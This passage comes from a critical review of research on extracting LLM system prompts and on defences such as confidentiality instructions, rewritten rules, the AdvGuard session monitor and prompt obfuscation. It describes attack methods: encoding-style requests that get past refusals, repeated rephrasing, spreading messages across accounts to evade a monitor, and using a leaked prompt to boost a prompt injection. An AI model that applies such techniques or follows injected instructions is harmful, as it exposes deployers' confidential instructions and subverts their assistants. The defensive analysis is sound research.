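sim(A, B) = (e_A · e_B) / (‖e_A‖ ‖e_B‖),

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of answers A and B. Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. One score compared answers to the same approach and another compared answers to different approaches. A model counted as extracted if the average of the two was at least 0.7. The team chose this threshold after looking at the scores. At 0.8, 30 of the 41 models would have passed, and at 0.85 only 19.

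The team logged only one attempt for MiniMax M2.1 and judged that it needed no further validation, although at least two answers are needed to check for agreement.

Agreement also can't show that a model had a system prompt. The team reached the models through OpenRouter, the API service that bambax had used, so some may not have had one. Twenty-nine of the 41 were open-weight models or community fine-tunes, which have a system prompt only if a hosting company adds one or the model's files include a default. Zheng and colleagues did not report checking whether the models had one. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but said it had no document to quote, which may have been true. The team called the text they got from GPT-5.2-Codex a "fictional template".

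Eleven of the models named the wrong company as their developer. Step3, made by the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on the approach, and still passed with a score of 0.77. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training data that contained other models' output. This explanation is sensible, but it means that the answers came from training and not from a system prompt, since StepFun is unlikely to have written a prompt naming DeepSeek as the developer.

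A model can even recite a real document that was never in its system prompt. In late 2025, people recovered a document from Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had used to train it. The model recalled the text from training rather than reading it from its input. Repeated attempts to extract such a text could agree closely without showing whether it came from the system prompt or from training.

The evidence is much better for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which certainly has prompts. It consists of a main agent and several helpers, each with its own prompt. The main agent disclosed its prompt on request and then extracted those of four helpers. The researchers compared the extracted prompt for one helper, Explore, with text that Piebald AI had recovered from the Claude Code software, and found a similarity of 0.94. Explore searches files, and both versions of its prompt ban creating,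 modifying or deleting them. The wording differs, so the agent recovered the meaning but not the exact text.

Grok 4.1 Fast's answer scored 0.89 against a prompt that its maker, xAI, had published. The team also tested two coding tools with public source code, and scored 0.87 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 on OpenAI's Codex CLI. An attacker can therefore often learn most of what a deployed assistant's prompt means, though how much varies a good deal even between similar products.

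### Telling a model to keep its prompt private

The obvious defence is to add a sentence to the prompt forbidding disclosure. Zhang and colleagues thought this inadequate because they had extracted Claude's and Bing Chat's prompts, which were supposed to be secret. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) found such instructions effective, but tested them only against attacks its authors had written by hand.

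Zheng and colleagues tested the defence on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, this time with system prompts they had supplied themselves. With no protection, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the original. A one-sentence ban on disclosure reduced the average by 6.0%, to 0.676, but made extraction slightly more successful on Claude. A much longer instruction, which described known kinds of attack and told the model to refuse them, reduced the average by 18.4%, to 0.587.

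These small reductions may understate how well the instructions worked. The researchers built each test prompt from what the same model had told them about itself in the earlier experiment, so a model that disclosed nothing and just described itself as usual could still score fairly high. A run without a system prompt would have shown how much of the remaining 0.587 was leakage, but they reported none.

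A score for overall meaning can also stay high when details are lost. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, by Shuaidong Li and colleagues, also measures the share of a prompt's important terms, such as its domain concepts and constraints, that appear in the extracted text. When Li and colleagues added an instruction against disclosure to GPT-4o's prompt, their own extraction method's similarity score fell only from 81% to 73%, but the share of important terms it recovered fell from 50% to 15%. They had not designed the method to get past a defence, so a determined attacker might do better. Still, the 6.0% in Zheng and colleagues' test could hide a similar loss of detail.

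The two measures can give very different results. On MobileAgent, an agent that operates a phone, one older method scored 74% for similarity but recovered none of the important terms. A text can therefore sound like a system prompt without containing much of it. Li and colleagues measured similarity differently from Zheng and colleagues, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

Zheng and colleagues mention in an appendix that they originally planted secrets such as API keys in their test prompts, but dropped the idea partly because the secrets "proved impractical to extract". This is more encouraging than the similarity scores for a company that has put a password in its prompt, but leaving it there is still risky because weaker models do reveal such secrets.

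### How much a leak helps an attacker

HiddenLayer had called a leaked prompt a blueprint for further attacks without testing whether it helped. Li and colleagues tried to measure this, using 150 test prompts that ranged from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. An older attack recovered less from the longer prompts. It also did worse when software removed the model's reasoning and tool calls and passed on only the final answer, as many commercial services do. Li and colleagues' own method did better than the older ones, but recovered on average only 31% of a prompt's important terms from GPT-4o.

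They then used the extracted prompts in a second attack, a prompt injection meant to make GPT-4o print a set phrase instead of doing its job. Their measure of a leak's harm, which they call adversarial utility, is

U = ASR(with the extracted prompt) − ASR(without it),

where ASR is the attack success rate. Without an extracted prompt the injection worked 13.33% of the time. With a prompt extracted by their own method it worked 76.67% of the time, so U was 63.34 percentage points. The least helpful extraction method still raised the rate to 40.67%, a gain of 27.34 points. (The paper's text puts this smallest gain at 6.67%, which doesn't match its table.)

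This result supports the blueprint argument less strongly than it appears to, because the two attacks differed in more than the leaked text. The attack without an extracted prompt used a blunt instruction to ignore the model's instructions, which is easy to recognise, while the request in the other attack was worded quite differently. The difference between their results therefore measures the combined effect of the new wording and the leaked prompt.

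The results for output2prompt, the least helpful method, suggest that wording mattered a lot. This method infers a prompt from ordinary answers, and it recovered only 0.34% of the important terms. Text with almost nothing specific from the real prompt should not triple an attack's success. Li and colleagues suggest that an attack needs only the critical constraints and tolerates errors in the rest, but output2prompt seems to have recovered hardly any of those constraints either. Repeating the experiment with identical wording, and with an unrelated prompt as a control, would show how much the leak contributed.

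The phrase GPT-4o printed was also harmless. The experiment shows that an attacker could redirect the model, but it did not test whether a leak would help with an unauthorised payment or a database query. The extracted prompts also generally helped in similar tests on agents that operate phones, websites and computers, although the attack did worse on one web agent, Browser Use.

### Three defences

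In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) used a reasoning model to strengthen a prompt by rewriting its loose request for confidentiality as explicit rules before the assistant went into use. The rules forbid disclosing any part of the protected text, or anything that would let someone reconstruct it, and take priority over whatever the user asks. The rewriting happens only once, so it does not slow the assistant down.

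They tested 46 prompts that contained sensitive details and that all the models had refused to disclose when asked directly. The models often disclosed them when the request looked like a formatting or encoding task, a weakness related to the one Policy Puppetry exploits. Across the 13 formats with reported results, the rewritten prompts reduced average leakage from 27% to 3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 39% to 15% on GPT-4.1-mini. On LLaMA-3-8B, a small open-weight model, leakage fell only from 50% to 41%.

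The averages overstate how well the defence works, because an attacker can try every format and keep the best. In the format that worked best against GPT-4.1-mini, rewriting the prompts reduced leakage only from 96% to 63%. However, the leak count makes the defence look worse, because it treats a paraphrase or a fragment the same as the full text. Sahu and colleagues used the same model to rewrite the prompts and to judge the results. They checked a sample of its judgements by hand but did not report how often the model's judgements matched their own. They also left out reasoning models because of their cost, so the results may not apply to the leading assistants of 2026.

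A second defence watches the conversation from outside the model. In Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, this is a program called AdvGuard, which reads each message before it reaches the assistant. A classifier first estimates how likely the message is to be an extraction attempt, and AdvGuard can block it immediately. Otherwise AdvGuard links the message to the most similar earlier one in the session, provided the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same request builds up a large group of linked messages, with the score

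s = Σ wᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the similarity between linked messages i and j. If the score is unusually high, a neural network examines the pattern of links, because a person revising an essay also sends many similar messages. If it decides that the pattern is an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

When the researchers mixed attacks with ordinary traffic, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the others. Against two attacks that adapted to its refusals, it cut the rate of exact prompt recovery from 73–95% to at most 1%. Those tests used small open models, including GPT-2 from 2019.

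AdvGuard starts analysing a conversation only once it has linked 30 messages. Zheng and colleagues' agent needed 2.8 turns on average, and 11 in the longest extraction they describe. Against such an agent, AdvGuard would depend on its single-message classifier. On its own, that classifier caught 69% of attack messages in one set of tests and at least 95% in another, so its performance depends heavily on the attack. An attacker could also spread messages over several accounts, a tactic Nayan and colleagues excluded from their tests.

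False alarms could also be a problem. One in ten messages in the researchers' mixed traffic was an attack, but a real customer service bot would probably see a far smaller share. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for every real attack.

The third defence removes the original text from the model's input, so the model has no original wording to repeat, however persuasive the request. A model converts the words it receives into embeddings before processing them. ProxyPrompt, which Zhuang and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the prompt's embeddings with a substitute that is trained until the model behaves much as it did with the original. Zheng and colleagues point out that this requires access to the model's weights and a way to feed it embeddings directly. A company that builds an assistant through OpenAI's or Anthropic's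 API has neither, so the provider would have to offer the defence itself.

For this reason, Zheng and colleagues did not test ProxyPrompt. Nayan and colleagues tested a similar defence, Prompt Obfuscation, which also replaces the prompt with an optimised version. Attackers recovered the exact prompt 0% to 4% of the time, in tests where unprotected models leaked 73% to 95% of the time. This is nearly as good as AdvGuard, and the defence does not have to recognise the attack. But a useful substitute has to produce the same behaviour as the original, so an attacker can still work out many of the rules by watching that behaviour.

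### Prompts that companies publish

Some companies voluntarily publish some of their system prompts. Anthropic has published those for Claude's web and mobile applications since August 2024. Willison (2026) writes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic also publishes old versions, so anyone can see what has changed. He compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a long new section against reproducing song lyrics. It had appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic.

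The published text is still incomplete. Anthropic does not publish the prompts for its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and it leaves out some instructions for the chat applications. Fable 5's published prompt allowed Claude to end an abusive conversation, but Fable 5.1's does not mention this. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model replied with detailed rules. According to the reply, these came from extra blocks that the application adds after the core prompt, depending on the features in use. The reply also listed blocks for memory, web search and creating files.

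This is a model's account of its own prompt and could be partly invented, but a leak supports it. According to Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, the version of Fable 5's prompt in a popular public collection of leaks includes memory and tool sections that Anthropic's published core lacks. Fable 5.1's prompt was in the same collection by 7 September 2026, when Breunig (2026) linked to it in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*. Readers can check part of the leaked text against the official one, and the remainder suggests what Anthropic left out.

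Claude Code's prompt is also hard to hide, because the program runs on the user's own computer and a user can read the prompt without persuading the model to disclose it. Training or monitoring the model would not prevent this. Piebald AI took the prompt from the software package, and Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, describes intercepting it in October 2025.

xAI publishes prompts for Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub. Igor Babuschkin, then at the company, wrote in a tweet he later deleted that "we do not protect our system prompts for a reason", which was that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do. But in July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, xAI blamed instructions that had never appeared in the published files. Willison concluded that updating the files by hand was inadequate and that xAI should publish each new prompt automatically.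 The episode shows why a voluntary archive is weaker than it looks: outsiders learned of the missing lines only because xAI had to explain a scandal.

In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat systems. He may not have been counting xAI, whose published prompts Zheng and colleagues had used to check extracted ones a few months earlier. According to Willison, OpenAI and Google do not publish the prompts for ChatGPT and the Gemini application, but they do publish those for their coding tools, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, because the tools are open source. Anthropic does not publish the prompts for its own coding tool, Claude Code.

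However, Willison wrote that OpenAI mostly no longer seemed to try to stop people from seeing its prompts. When it introduced ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, he asked for the instructions in several ways, got the same text each time and concluded that it was probably real. But that August he found it very hard to get GPT-5 to reveal its apparent hidden prompt through the API, and he asked OpenAI to document the prompt so that developers would know everything they were sending to the model.
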